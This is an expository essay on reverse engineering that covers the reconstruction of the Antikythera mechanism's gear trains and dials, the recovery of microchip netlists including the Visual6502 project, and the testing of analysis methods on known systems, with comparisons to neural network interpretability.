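Albert Rehm, a German philologist, realised around 1905 that the device calculated astronomical positions. Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, spent twenty years studying it. In 1974 he described 27 gears in the main fragment, using the first X-rays of the device, which the radiologist Charalambos Karakalos had taken. An ordinary X-ray shows all the layers superimposed, so Price "could see only a puzzle of overlapping gears", as Tony Freeth, a mathematician and film-maker, wrote in Scientific American's *Decoding an Ancient Computer* (2009).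 Price misread one of the connections. Michael Wright, a curator at London's Science Museum, and the computer scientist Allan Bromley later took the first three-dimensional X-rays and showed that Price's arrangement had to be wrong.

In 2005 a group that Freeth had formed with the astronomer Mike Edmunds brought an eight-ton X-ray machine to Athens, because the fragments were too fragile to travel. The machine performed computed tomography, which combines many X-ray images into a three-dimensional map that researchers can view in thin slices. The group could now distinguish gears a millimetre apart and found more than 2,000 characters of text hidden inside the fragments.

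### Counting teeth that are missing

A gear's number of teeth determines what it calculates. If a gear with 64 teeth drives one with 38, the second turns 64/38 times for each turn of the first. But most of the surviving gears are incomplete, so researchers have to estimate how many teeth they once had.

In *Decoding the ancient Greek astronomical calculator known as the Antikythera Mechanism* (2006), Freeth, Bitsakis and colleagues measured the angle from each gear's centre to the tips of its remaining teeth. They compared these angles with those of gears with evenly spaced teeth, and looked for the number of teeth that gave the smallest average error. Where corrosion had made the centre unclear, they varied its position too. Sometimes more than one number of teeth fitted.

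The teeth of a 222-tooth gear are only 0.007 degrees further apart than those of a 223-tooth gear. Over 50 surviving teeth, the difference adds up to 0.36 degrees, less than a quarter of the distance from one tooth to the next, and the makers cut these teeth by hand.

Astronomy helped Freeth choose between the candidates. He estimated from the surviving part of the lower back dial that the whole dial had between 220 and 225 divisions. Babylonian astronomers knew that eclipses repeat after 223 lunar months, a period now called the Saros, so 223 was the obvious choice. He then needed a gear with 223 teeth to drive the dial, because 223 is prime and no combination of smaller gears can produce it exactly. Karakalos had estimated 222 teeth for the large gear at the back, but Wright had already revised this to 223, and Edmunds confirmed Wright's count.

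This reasoning could become circular if researchers chose a tooth count because it fitted a known period and then cited the count as evidence that the device used that period. The best protection is a chain of several gears whose tooth counts must all work together.

### The Moon's gears

A chain of gears drove the Moon's pointer. In the Metonic cycle, the Moon goes through 235 lunar months in 19 years and returns to almost exactly the same phase on the same date. The Moon gains one lap on the Sun each lunar month, and the Sun goes round the zodiac 19 times in those 19 years. The Moon therefore goes round 235 + 19 = 254 times, and each circuit is called a sidereal month. To be correct, the pointer has to turn 254/19 times a year.

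| Driving gear | Driven gear | Turns a year of the driven gear |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 38 | 32/19, or 1.68 |
| 48 | 24 | 64/19, or 3.37 |
| 127 | 32 | 254/19, or 13.37 |
| 32 | 32 | 254/19, in the opposite direction |

The first gear turns once a year, so the Moon's pointer turns 64/38 × 48/24 × 127/32 = 254/19 times a year. A final pair of gears leaves this ratio unchanged and only makes the Moon's pointer turn in the same direction as the Sun's. Wright (2025), in *The Antikythera Mechanism as a Mechanical Artefact*, treats this ratio as certain.

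The ratio alone would not have been enough to work out the gears, and only the fragments show which gear train the makers used. Wright points out that 128/38 × 127/32 also equals 254/19, and that this shorter train would have run with less friction.

The Moon speeds up and slows down as it orbits. The motion that drives the mechanism's Moon pointer passes through four gears with 50 teeth each, which looked pointless because equal gears normally leave the speed unchanged. Wright had noticed that a pin on one gear fits into a slot on the next, and that the two turn on axes about a millimetre apart, so the second runs alternately ahead of and behind the first. He saw no use for this in the mechanism and dismissed it. The 2006 paper by Freeth and colleagues identified the pin and slot as a mechanical version of the Moon theory of Hipparchos, a Greek astronomer of the second century BC. Their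 measurements imply a variation of 6.5 degrees, compared with 5.9 or 4.5 degrees from Hipparchos's own figures. They think the difference is probably within measurement error, while Wright says the device matches the theory qualitatively but not quantitatively.

The place in the zodiac where the Moon moves slowest also drifts, going all the way round in about nine years. To reproduce this, the pin and slot ride on the 223-tooth gear, which has to turn at the rate of the drift. The two known cycles give that rate. The Moon returns to its slowest point 239 times in 223 lunar months, so the drift in turns per year is

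254/19 − (235 × 239)/(19 × 223) = 477/4237

which is about 0.1126, and 477 is 9 × 53. Freeth reached the same number by trial and error. In Scientific American he recalls that an input gear with 27 teeth made the large gear slightly too fast, and one with 26 made it slightly too slow. He tried an impossible 26½, and his calculator showed the right answer to nine decimal places. Then he realised that twice 26½ is 53, and that Wright had already estimated 53 teeth for one of the gears involved. The complete train is

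64/38 × 53/96 × 27/223 = 477/4237

The 27-tooth gear is lost, but the scans show the broken end of its shaft. The 53-tooth count is better evidence than a count that researchers chose to suit the theory, because 53 teeth are awkward to cut and Wright had estimated the number before anyone knew why the makers would need it.

### What the makers wrote

The makers covered much of the outside of the mechanism with Greek text, which Freeth compares to an instruction manual. By 2009 his group had read about 3,000 of perhaps 15,000 characters, which gave them some of the documentation that reverse engineers normally lack.

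One phrase in the newly scanned text translates as "spiral divided into 235 sections". This confirmed Price's suggestion that the upper back dial showed the 235 months of the Metonic cycle, and Wright's argument that the dial was a spiral. On the lower dial, the letter sigma, for *selene* (Moon), marks months with possible lunar eclipses, and eta, for *helios* (Sun), marks months with possible solar eclipses. The marked months are one, five or six months apart. When Freeth and colleagues compared the 16 marks they had found with modern calculations of eclipses between 400 and 1 BC, the pattern matched exactly for 121 starting dates. That is good evidence that the dial was for predicting eclipses, but it leaves open which years the makers had in mind.

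Reading the text also corrected a mistake about the small dial inside the calendar spiral, which is divided into quarters. Researchers had thought it counted the 76-year Callippic cycle, which consists of four Metonic cycles, and the 2006 paper reported that the quarters were what such a dial required. Freeth then read the word NEMEA beside one of them. The historian Alexander Jones recognised this as a reference to the Nemean Games, an athletic festival, and the other labels included Olympia. The dial showed which games were due in each year of a four-year cycle. The Callippic interpretation was astronomically plausible, and only the labels showed that it was wrong.

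### A model of the missing front

The large wheel at the front of Fragment A turns once a year. Its four spokes have holes and flattened areas, and its rim has the remains of pillars, so it must once have carried other parts. The text on the back cover names the five planets known in antiquity and describes them as little spheres moving in circles. Most researchers conclude that the front showed the planets, although at most one of the gears that moved them survives.

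Seen from Earth, a planet sometimes reverses direction against the stars. Greek astronomers explained this by having the planet move on a small circle whose centre moves round a larger one. A gear mounted on another turning gear can reproduce this motion, as long as its speed matches the planet's cycle. For Venus, a simple choice was five cycles in eight years. Freeth used this ratio in a model he described at a conference in 2012. His *Building the Cosmos in the Antikythera Mechanism* calls the model the first that "matches all the surviving evidence".

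In 2016, researchers read two unexpected numbers in the scans of the front cover, 462 in the section on Venus and 442 in the section on Saturn. Freeth and colleagues interpret them as referring to 289 cycles of Venus in 462 years and 427 cycles of Saturn in 442 years. In their 2021 paper, they say that no earlier reconstruction came close to matching the data.

The long Venus period makes mechanical sense. The Babylonians had an accurate relation of 720 cycles in 1,151 years, but 1,151 is prime and would have required a gear with 1,151 teeth. By contrast, 289 is 17 × 17, and 462 is 2 × 3 × 7 × 11, so small gears can produce the ratio. The single gear in Fragment D has 63 teeth, a reliable count because only three are missing, and 63 shares the factors 3 and 7 with 462. The makers riveted it to a disk of the right size to carry a pin for Venus. The proposed train is

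51/44 × 34/63 = 289/462

with one more gear, of 26 teeth, that passes the motion on without changing the ratio. Of these five gears, only the one with 63 teeth exists.

The gears had to fit into a small space. The lengths of the pillars leave 15.0 millimetres for the gears for the mean Sun, Mercury, Venus and a pointer related to eclipses, and 9.7 millimetres for most of the remaining gears. The model fits the first group in nine layers. All the planets' gears had to have fewer than 100 teeth.

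The periods of Mercury, Mars and Jupiter are illegible. To restore them, the 2021 paper combines pairs of known Babylonian ratios, p/q and r/s, into (p + r)/(q + s), then repeats the step with the results. It keeps ratios that are accurate, have only small prime factors, and let planets share gears. For Mercury this gives 1,513 cycles in 480 years. Since 1,513 is 17 × 89, Mercury and Venus can share a fixed gear with 51 teeth, which is 3 × 17.

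The same procedure produces the Venus and Saturn periods found in the text, but this is a weak test because its inventors devised it to explain those two numbers. Shaw, in *Gears within Gears*, a 2021 piece for the *London Review of Books*, found the puzzle-solving spectacular but questioned the press release's claim that the method came from the philosopher Parmenides. The claim rests on a modern scholar's controversial reading of a dialogue by Plato, and Freeth conceded the point. Shaw added that it would be astonishing if the makers had used precisely these gears.

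| Part of the reconstruction | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Moon's pointer turns 254 times in 19 years | Surviving gears |
| Back dials with 235 and 223 divisions | Surviving divisions, gear ratios and text |
| Planets on the front | Text, and traces of lost parts on the large wheel |
| 462-year period for Venus | Number in the text; the 289 cycles are an inference |
| Gears for Venus | One gear; the others follow from the period and the space |
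| Periods of Mercury, Mars and Jupiter | Inference from the method that gives Venus and Saturn |
| Gears for the Sun's uneven motion and the outer planets | No direct evidence |

The complete model has 69 gears, more than twice as many as survive. Freeth and colleagues write that they cannot claim it is a replica, but they stress that few designs fit the constraints.

### Other reconstructions

Wright built the first working model with all five planets, using pointers that turn on a common centre. In his 2012 paper, Freeth admired the model but thought it implausible. The model places axles between the spokes instead of on them, does not use the pillars, and needs a box projecting from the front, although other evidence shows that the mechanism's front was flat. Wright accepts that the 2021 design may be closer to correct, but reserves judgement on features that nobody has yet tested in practice.

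The Sun appears to move through the zodiac at a varying speed, and researchers have proposed two ways the mechanism could have shown this. The 2021 model uses three gears, none of which survives. Voulgaris, Mouratidis and Vossinakis (2025), in *Reconstructing the Antikythera Mechanism's Central Front Dial Parts*, need no additional gears because they give the twelve signs on the dial unequal widths, so a steadily moving pointer takes longer to cross some than others. They argue that this requires the fewest hypotheses. However, they belong to a group of researchers who have proposed other displays in place of the planets, and such proposals have to account for the text about planets.

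The mechanism's user had to move the calendar ring by one day every four years to keep it in step with the Sun. *Is there something missing from the Antikythera Mechanism?* (2024) reports that people operating working replicas often forgot to do this, and concludes that the original must have had a small dial to remind its user. The forgetting shows that a reminder would have been useful, but it is weaker evidence for the dial than a surviving gear or label would be.

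Wright suggests that people altered the mechanism twice in antiquity. The Moon's train and the train to the back dials start from the same 64-tooth gear, and each continues with its own 38-tooth gear, although one could have served both. The two 38-tooth gears turn at the same speed under similar loads, yet for no practical reason one turns on a fixed stud and the other is fixed to a rotating shaft. The next shaft in each train also has a different kind of support. Wright thinks the device first had only a front dial, that a later mechanic added the pin and slot for the Moon, and that the back dials came last.

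This would explain the odd position of the 53-tooth gear. It comes early in the train, so the trains to the two back dials each need another 53-tooth gear to cancel its effect. The 2006 paper describes the design as very economical. Wright calls it ingenious but poor, and shows that four pairs of gears could have replaced six. If the back dials came later, their maker was extending a train that somebody had built for another purpose. Wright also warns that it may be impossible to fit every surviving detail into one coherent design, because altered instruments often keep traces of an earlier state. If he is right, a model could be wrong because it uses every feature of the large wheel.

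### The calendar ring and its missing holes

A ring on the front dial carries the names of Egyptian months. The Egyptian year had 365 days, so researchers assumed the ring had 365 divisions. The ring sits over a circle of small holes for a locking pin, and the 2006 paper estimated from their spacing that there had been 363 to 365 holes. In 2020, Chris Budiselic and colleagues measured the 81 surviving holes on new X-ray images and argued for 354, the number of days in twelve lunar months. But their 99% confidence interval, 346.8 to 367.2, still included 365.

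Woan and Bayley (2024), in *An improved calendar ring hole-count for the Antikythera mechanism*, reanalysed the same measurements. They assumed that the holes were evenly spaced around a circular ring, which later broke into sections that shifted and rotated slightly. They used 79 holes in six sections. Each section had three unknowns, two for position and one for rotation. The ring's radius, its original number of holes and the typical sizes of two kinds of error added four more. Their program explored combinations of all 22 unknowns and calculated how probable each number of holes was, allowing for every plausible value of the other unknowns.

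Distinguishing between two kinds of error in the holes' positions made the biggest difference, reducing the uncertainty of the result to about a third. The holes stray from the circle by only 0.028 millimetres, but their spacing along it varies by 0.129 millimetres. Woan and Bayley suggest that the maker scratched a circle and punched holes along the groove, measuring each gap separately.

| Number of holes | Probability, 79 holes | Probability, without holes beside breaks and two short sections |
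|---|---|---|
| 353 | 7.8% | 20.6% |
| 354 | 19.2% | 27.1% |
| 355 | 28.2% | 22.5% |
| 356 | 24.8% | 11.7% |
| 360 | 0.08% | 0.01% |

The best estimate was 355.2 holes, or 354.1 when the less trustworthy measured holes were excluded, give or take about 1.4. With all 79 measured holes included, 354 is about 229 times more probable than 360, and 365 is not plausible under these assumptions. The measurements alone don't distinguish 354 from neighbouring counts, but 354 is the length of a lunar year in days, which makes it stand out just as 223 stood out between 220 and 225.

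Outside knowledge conflicts here, because the Egyptian month names suggest a 365-day year and the holes suggest a 354-day lunar year. Wright finds no fault with the measurements, but cannot see why a device built around the accurate 19-year cycle would use a 354-day year in its main display. Fragment C has no surface that joins any other fragment, so the ring could have belonged to a different instrument on the same ship. Wright mentions this possible explanation but does not adopt it.

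### Whether the gears would have turned

Tooth counts show what a mechanism would calculate if its gears were perfect. *Reconstructing the lost eclipse events of the Saros spiral* (2022) criticizes computer reconstructions for assuming an ideal device, although the real gears had errors that are now hard to measure.

Szigety and Arenas (2025), in *The Impact of Triangular-Toothed Gears on the Functionality of the Antikythera Mechanism*, simulated such errors. The mechanism's triangular teeth make each driven gear speed up and slow down slightly as they engage, whereas the curved sides of modern gear teeth keep the motion steady. The triangular shape alone hardly mattered in the simulation, since with perfectly made teeth the Moon's pointer was typically off by 0.6 degrees.

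Szigety and Arenas then added the uneven spacing and off-centre axles that Edmunds had estimated from the scans. The gears jammed in 90% of the 30 runs. On average, the Moon's train stopped after 129 days of simulated time and the eclipse train after 121. They conclude that either the mechanism never worked or its original errors were smaller than Edmunds's figures. They favour the second explanation, because corrosion may have deformed the gears, the scans may not show the tips of the teeth precisely, and many gears are incomplete.

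Wright's experience also counts against the idea that the mechanism never worked. He deliberately built his first model somewhat crudely. Other scholars thought only a very finely made instrument could run, and he says they were mistaken.

Even if the mechanism ran, it might have been inaccurate. When Szigety and Arenas gave every gear the largest errors it could tolerate without jamming, the Moon's pointer typically strayed by 9.5 degrees, more than the 6.5-degree variation that the pin and slot were meant to show. Edmunds had already concluded that errors would hide the variation, and that the device was more for educational display than for precise prediction. Researchers identified the pin and slot by matching their design to a theory, but a user might never have noticed their effect on the pointer.

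### How far knowledge of the sky could go

Researchers had a short list of numbers to look for, taken from astronomical cycles. Freeth, Jones and colleagues (2008) write in *Calendars with Olympiad display and eclipse prediction on the Antikythera Mechanism* that the Metonic and Saros cycles account for the tooth counts of all the surviving gears except one. Without those cycles, 222 and 223 would have been equally plausible tooth counts for a damaged gear. An analyst looking for features in a language model has no comparable list.

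Codebreakers could test a reconstruction on the next day's messages, but nobody has found a second Antikythera mechanism to test one on. The closest equivalent has been inscriptions that researchers read only after proposing a design. These inscriptions supported the 235-month spiral but ruled out the Callippic dial and the simple period for Venus, both of which had fitted everything known at the time. A reconstruction that fits all the surviving evidence may therefore not be the only one that does.

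More fragments might settle whether the makers showed the Sun's uneven motion with gears or with an uneven scale. An analyst of a neural network already has every part, but researchers have shown that several explanations can still fit the same network.

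## How a microchip is reverse-engineered

A microchip contains thousands to billions of transistors, which are tiny electrical switches, and metal wires that connect them. An analyst with several copies of a chip and the right equipment can in principle find every part of it, whereas researchers will never have all the gears of the Antikythera mechanism. The result is a netlist, which is a list of the chip's logic gates and the connections between them. The gates and wires have no names, so the analyst still has to work out what each group of gates does and what the whole chip is for.

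*Can you reverse engineer an ASIC*, which the trading firm Jane Street published in August 2026 to introduce a puzzle, explains how engineers make a modern chip. They describe it in a language such as Verilog, which looks much like a programming language. Software then translates the description into logic gates, positions the gates and draws the wires between them.

*HWRE-Bench* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists what is lost in these steps. Translating the design into gates discards the names, the division into modules and the grouping of single bits into numbers. Placing the gates then turns a list of connections into a drawing. Compiling a program loses less, because an addition in a binary is still an instruction that an analyst can look up, while in a netlist it is spread over dozens or hundreds of gates. In this respect, a netlist resembles a neural network's weights more closely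 than the binary in Olah's comparison does.

Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), reviewed 187 papers from two decades of research on hardware reverse engineering. They divide reverse engineering into recovering a netlist and analysing it.

### From the chip to the netlist

A chip is a stack of layers, with the transistors at the bottom and metal wiring above them. Small vertical connections called vias link adjacent layers. To see the lower layers, the analyst must open the package and remove the upper layers one by one, keeping the surface flat and stopping before she damages the layer beneath. This destroys the chip. Analysts often cut straight through a spare copy first to see what each layer is made of and how thick it is.

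Analysts next photograph each layer as a grid of overlapping tiles, because modern chips require an electron microscope, which captures only a small area at a time. Software joins the tiles by matching their overlaps, then lines up the layers so that each via meets the right wires above and below.

Analysts used to identify the components by crawling over printed photographs, but chips now have far too many transistors for that. One automatic method relies on standard cells, the ready-made gates from which designers build most logic. Software compares each part of the image with pictures of known cells. Analysts without these pictures can collect them from the chip itself by looking for recurring shapes. Other programs use machine learning to label wires, vias and transistors. They need many labelled examples, and a model that works on one chip often fails on another because the shapes, materials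 and image quality differ.

Finally, software follows the wires and vias from cell to cell and records what connects to what. If it has recognised only transistors, it also has to work out which gate each small group of them forms, usually by comparing their connections with those of known gates.

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip that its buyer can configure as almost any digital circuit by loading a file. It can be reverse-engineered without a microscope because the file contains the netlist, but manufacturers keep the file's format secret. Researchers work out the format by creating designs with the manufacturer's own software. They change one element at a time and compare the resulting files, an experiment the codebreakers at Bletchley Park could never run on Tunny.

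A mistake in any step affects the later ones. A speck of dust can hide a wire, or residue from an upper layer can distort the image. The software may then connect two wires that are separate on the chip. Karadağ and colleagues write that a perfect result requires several copies of the same chip, and that people will still have to correct the software's output by hand. Yet almost all published methods for analysing netlists assume the netlist has no errors.

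Published research is also well behind the industry. Manufacturers label each generation of chips with a length in nanometres, and newer generations have smaller numbers. Of the 40 papers that gave this length, most covered chips of 180 to 28 nanometres, generations that date from 1999 to 2010. Only four covered 22 nanometres or below, and none covered the transistor design that manufacturers adopted around 2022. But governments, defence contractors and specialised companies do most of the practical work, and they may be able to do more than they publish.

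### The recovery of the MOS 6502

The MOS 6502 processor came out in 1975 and ran the Apple II. Slightly different versions ran the Atari 2600 and the Nintendo Entertainment System. The magazine Archaeology reported in 2011 that the engineer who drew the 6502's schematic no longer knew where the drawing was. Greg James, a graphics software engineer, bought two of the chips for $10 each in 2009 and set out to recover the design with the brothers Barry and Brian Silverman. They called their project Visual6502.

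The 6502 was a good choice because its features are large enough to see with an ordinary light microscope. *Visualizing a Classic CPU in Action* (James, Silverman and Silverman, 2010) describes photographing the surface, stripping the chip down to its silicon base, photographing it again and aligning the two images. James then drew the outline of every wire, via and conducting region as a polygon. A few geometric rules were enough to turn the polygons into a netlist. For example, there is a transistor wherever a polysilicon wire crosses a conducting strip in the base.

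The Visual6502 team spent about two months trying to outline the chip's parts automatically. According to the team's *F.A.Q*, dirt, damage and ambiguous shapes in the photographs made correcting the automatic outlines slower than drawing clean ones by hand. Jonas and Kording write in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017) that computer-vision algorithms identified the regions and transistors, but the team's own account is the better source.

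James drew the chip in his spare time between 11 November and 12 December 2009. According to the team's 2010 conference slides, the simulated chip was starting up well by 26 December. The team made eight errors in more than 20,000 components and caught them all while James was still drawing. An earlier project on the Intel 4004 processor had transcribed the chip's features into schematics and needed a long period of debugging.

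To test the 3,510-transistor netlist, the team simulated it together with the Atari 2600's video chip, whose circuit they had recovered in the same way. By July 2010 the two simulated chips were producing pictures from Space Invaders and Pitfall. Another enthusiast loaded the 6502 netlist into an FPGA, connected it to a real Atari 2600 and ran games.

This is strong evidence, because a game is likely to crash or misbehave if the processor gets even one common instruction wrong. But no game uses everything a processor can do. The team calls its model 100% accurate, whereas *The MOS 6502 and the Best Layout Guy in the World* (Cox, 2011) concludes from the games that the netlist is "probably (very close to) correct". The simulation also simplifies the physics by making transistors switch instantly and using a rule of thumb to set the voltage when two wires without a power source connect.

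The team stressed in its slides that it did all this "without having to know a thing about CPU instructions". It had a working copy of the 6502 and could watch every wire in it, but it believed that almost nobody except the original designers understood how the physical chip carried out its instructions. Working that out was a separate job. Cox describes a December 2010 talk in which Michael Steil used the netlist to explain details of the chip's operation, including undocumented features. The project's own wiki, copied on the NESdev Wiki, lists "more interpretive material", such as the timing of data moving through the chip, separately from the photographs and the extracted netlist.

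### From transistors to a one-bit adder

In a small textbook example of this interpretive work, a netlist has 18 transistors, and its wires are labeled only w1 to w12. Two of the transistors connect w4 to ground in series. One conducts when w1 is at high voltage and the other when w2 is. A pull-up component keeps w4 high unless both transistors conduct. So w4 is low only when w1 and w2 are both high, which means the two transistors and the pull-up form a NAND gate. The other 16 transistors form eight more NAND gates, so the analyst can replace the whole list with nine gates.

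| Gate | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | w1, w2 | w4 |
| 2 | w1, w4 | w5 |
| 3 | w2, w4 | w6 |
| 4 | w5, w6 | w7 |
| 5 | w7, w3 | w8 |
| 6 | w7, w8 | w9 |
| 7 | w3, w8 | w10 |
| 8 | w9, w10 | w11 |
| 9 | w4, w8 | w12 |

Wires w1, w2 and w3 are not the output of any gate, so they must be the inputs. The analyst can find out what gates 1 to 4 do together by trying all four combinations of w1 and w2, writing 1 for high and 0 for low.

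| w1 | w2 | w4 | w5 | w6 | w7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last column is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1, a function called XOR. Gates 5 to 8 have the same arrangement, with w7 and w3 as inputs, so they must form another XOR. This means w11 is 1 when an odd number of the three inputs are 1. Gate 9 sets w12 to 1 when at least two of the three inputs are 1.

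| Inputs equal to 1 | w12 | w11 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| One | 0 | 1 |
| Two | 1 | 0 |
| Three | 1 | 1 |

w12 and w11, read as a binary number, give the number of inputs that are 1. The circuit is a one-bit adder. It adds one bit from each of two numbers and a carry from the column to the right, as a person does when adding on paper.

The analyst cannot tell from the nine gates alone which input is the carry, because swapping any two inputs leaves both outputs unchanged. The surrounding connections have to be checked too. An adder for eight-bit numbers can consist of eight copies of the circuit in a row, with w12 of each copy connected to w3 of the next. That makes w3 the carry, and the direction of the chain gives the order of the bits. Even then, the analyst cannot tell from the adder whether high voltage stands for 1 or 0, because reversing every input and output bit of an adder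 gives another adder. The British could not tell Tunny's dots from its crosses for a similar reason.

Shirriff (2017), in *Reverse-engineering the surprisingly advanced ALU of the 8008 microprocessor*, traced the 20 transistors that handle one bit in the arithmetic/logic unit (ALU) of an early Intel processor and worked out which logic gates they form. Jonas and Kording, who tried neuroscience methods on the 6502 microprocessor, describe the levels above the gates. One-bit adders form a byte-wide adder inside the ALU, and an instruction decoder switches the ALU and the registers, which store single bytes, on and off in the right order. Engineers understand the 6502 at all these levels.

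### Dividing a netlist into modules

In the example, the analyst could guess that all 18 transistors belonged together. Normally she starts with what researchers call a "sea of gates". *Hardware Reverse Engineering* (2019) describes the usual starting point as a netlist with no information about modules, gate and signal names, or the settings of the software that produced it. Karadağ and colleagues divide the work from there into four steps: partitioning, module identification, algorithmic recovery and sensemaking.

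The chip in Jane Street's puzzle is small enough to illustrate all four. The firm gave readers the chip's layout, asked them to find out what it did, and received about 400 submissions. According to Jane Street's *Results from the ASIC puzzle* (October 2026), the chip checks solutions to Star Battle, a puzzle in which the player places stars on an 11-by-11 grid. Every row, column and outlined region must contain exactly two stars, and no two stars may touch.

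| Step | What the analyst finds | In the puzzle chip |
|---|---|---|
| Partitioning | Which gates belong together | Small groups of gates, many of them alike |
| Module identification | What each group is | Two-bit counters, a 121-bit memory and a delay line |
| Algorithmic recovery | What the modules compute together over time | Read 121 bits, count the ones in each row, column and region, and check neighbouring squares |
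| Sensemaking | What the computation is for | Checking a Star Battle solution |

To partition a chip, analysts can look for places where few wires cross. These are likely boundaries because designers divide a chip into modules that do most of their processing internally and exchange relatively few signals. Repeated blocks and shared control signals are also clues. A processor that handles eight-bit numbers needs similar logic for each bit, and its designers usually repeat one block eight times. The bits of a number also tend to be stored at the same moment, so the memory elements that hold them often share a control signal. Eight similar blocks with a common control wire therefore probably handle the bits of a single byte.

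An analyst can identify a module by comparing it with a library of known parts. Some programs look for the same arrangement of gates, but this fails when designers have built a familiar function in an unfamiliar way. The 74181, an arithmetic chip used in many 1970s minicomputers, can add two four-bit numbers, but Shirriff's *Inside the vintage 74181 ALU chip* (2017) points out that its diagram looks like "a random pile of gates" instead of a row of standard adders. Other programs therefore compare what a group of gates computes, regardless of its arrangement. Specialised searches can also find the chains of carries in arithmetic, the memory elements of counters and the repetitive structure of some ciphers.

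Solvers of the Jane Street puzzle also had help from outside the chip. Van Driel and Post's *Reverse engineering an ASIC* describes how the cell names, which the firm had deliberately left in the file, identified a manufacturing process with public documentation. The solvers could then look up what each layer was and what each cell did, instead of working it out from the shapes.

### Confirming a guess

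An analyst who thinks a group of gates is an adder can test it on some inputs, but a few correct outputs do not prove that it is one. The puzzle came with one example input and its expected output. Alejandro Soto Franco's model of the chip reproduced this output despite a serious mistake. Some cells on the chip only supply a constant 1, and the model left all of them at 0, which disabled the rule that stars may not touch. Soto Franco found the mistake by comparing the model with a separate simulator on more inputs.

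Trying every input is practical only for small modules. An adder for two 32-bit numbers and a carry has 65 input bits, so it has about 3.7 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs. A computer testing a billion per second would need more than a thousand years to try them all.

Formal equivalence checking compares unknown gates with a known design, such as a standard adder, without testing each input separately. A program treats both circuits as logical formulas and searches for an input on which their outputs differ. Because it can rule out large groups of inputs at once, it can often prove that no such input exists. If it finds one, the analyst can study that counterexample.

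To set up the comparison, the analyst needs to know which wire corresponds to which bit. In an adder, the lowest input bits can affect every bit of the result through carries, while the highest input bits affect only the highest bits of the result. In some methods, the analyst also sets all the inputs to 0, or only one of them to 1, and checks which outputs respond.

A proof of equivalence covers every input, which the Visual6502 team could not do by running games. But it only compares the guess with the recovered netlist, so it cannot reveal a wire that someone misread on a photograph. It also doesn't show that anyone has understood the chip. Zhou and colleagues point out that a correct netlist is already an exact model of the chip's behaviour, so an analyst who copied it without reading it would pass an equivalence check. They therefore set tasks that a copy cannot solve, such as writing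 software to operate an undocumented device. *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (2026) proves equivalence for one piece of the netlist at a time and also measures how much shorter the new description is than the original, so a copy scores badly. Brevity is a reasonable sign of understanding, though a short description can still leave out what the chip is for.

### From modules to a purpose

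After identifying the modules, an analyst has to work out what they do together. This is harder because a chip does different things at different times. Many chips contain a state machine, which stores the current stage of a task and determines the next one. Since the next stage depends on the current one, the memory elements that store the stage feed back into themselves through the logic. Analysts search the netlist for these loops, calculate which stages can follow each stage, and draw the result as a graph.

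The search works well if the state machine forms a small loop of its own. In real designs, data and control logic often influence each other, so a single large loop can contain both. Klix and colleagues tried to get around this by simulating the netlist on realistic inputs and tracing the results by hand. They also built an automated tool that combines ordinary simulation with symbolic simulation, in which symbols replace specific values, and writes a Python program that behaves the same way as the hardware. Karadağ and colleagues found few other attempts to combine the results of the earlier steps.

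They found even less on sensemaking. In the only published approach, an expert in the relevant field studies the results by hand. The puzzle chip shows why this is hard to automate. Someone could recover every counter and state exactly which grids the chip accepts without realising that the rules belong to a published puzzle. The netlist doesn't contain this information, so they would need to have seen Star Battle before or search for a game with the same rules.

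Most research has concentrated on partitioning and module identification, often under favourable conditions. *REVERSIM* (2023) notes that automated methods tend to do best on netlists that researchers generated themselves from well-understood designs. Some methods also assume that another program has already divided the netlist correctly. Karadağ and colleagues observe that problems researchers described in 1999 are still central, and that new papers rarely build on earlier ones or even compare results with them.

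The reviewers also tried to reproduce published results. Of the 187 papers, 31 said they provided tools or data, making 30 packages because two papers shared one. The reviewers obtained all or part of 25 packages, including 20 tools, and got every tool to run. They reproduced key results for only seven papers, or 4% of the 187.

The other 96% may still be right, but outsiders have to take most of the field's reported success rates on trust. Most papers published nothing to test, and the attempts that failed did so mainly because chip images, netlists or scoring programs were missing. Legal restrictions explain part of this, since a company may own the design that a researcher photographed. The reviewers add that researchers have no agreed definition of a correct answer, because people reverse-engineer chips for different reasons. Sun and Toneva describe a similar gap in research on neural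 networks.

### How designers' habits help

A complete wiring diagram, or netlist, is only the start of understanding a chip. The 6502 team finished its netlist before anyone used it to explain the chip, and a proof of equivalence can succeed without any explanation. Analysts can get further largely because chips are designed by people, who reuse parts they already understand.

In the 1980s, Intel's designers had software arrange and connect parts of the 386 processor. These regions look like unstructured stripes in a photograph, but *Reverse engineering standard cell logic in the Intel 386 processor* (Shirriff, 2024) shows that they consist of rows of standard cells. An analyst who works out one cell can recognise every copy of it. Modern chips still use standard cells, though much smaller ones. Similarly, an analyst who has identified a module such as an adder can treat it as a single part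 instead of a set of gates.

The methods work less well where these habits are harder to see. Design software may merge logic across the boundary between two modules to save space or time, and researchers have tested some identification methods only on netlists without such merging. A search for standard adders fails on the 74181 because its designers wanted speed. In both cases the chip still works, but the analyst has lost a clue. Designers keep most modules separate because they have to test, correct and reuse them. Training does not require a neural network to have separate modules or reusable parts.

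## Testing analysis methods on systems whose workings are known

Engineers understand the 6502 at every level, so anyone can test a method of analysis on it by comparing the method's results with what the chip really does. Researchers call such an independently known answer ground truth. Nobody has ground truth for a brain or an ordinary trained network, so neuroscientists and neural network researchers have tested their methods on systems whose workings are known.

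### Neuroscience methods on a video-game processor

Jonas and Kording studied a simulation of the 6502 processor as if it were an animal's brain. The simulation uses the netlist that the Visual6502 team recovered from photographs. The three behaviours they studied were starting up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The researchers could record all 3,510 transistors without noise, at about 1.5 gigabytes per second, and disable any of them. They also knew what a good explanation would look like, because computer science students learn how a processor works.

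Jonas and Kording began with ablation, which neuroscientists call lesioning. They disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, disabling any of 1,560 others stopped all three games, and disabling any of the remaining 385 stopped one or two. A transistor whose loss stops only Donkey Kong could be mistaken for a "Donkey Kong transistor".

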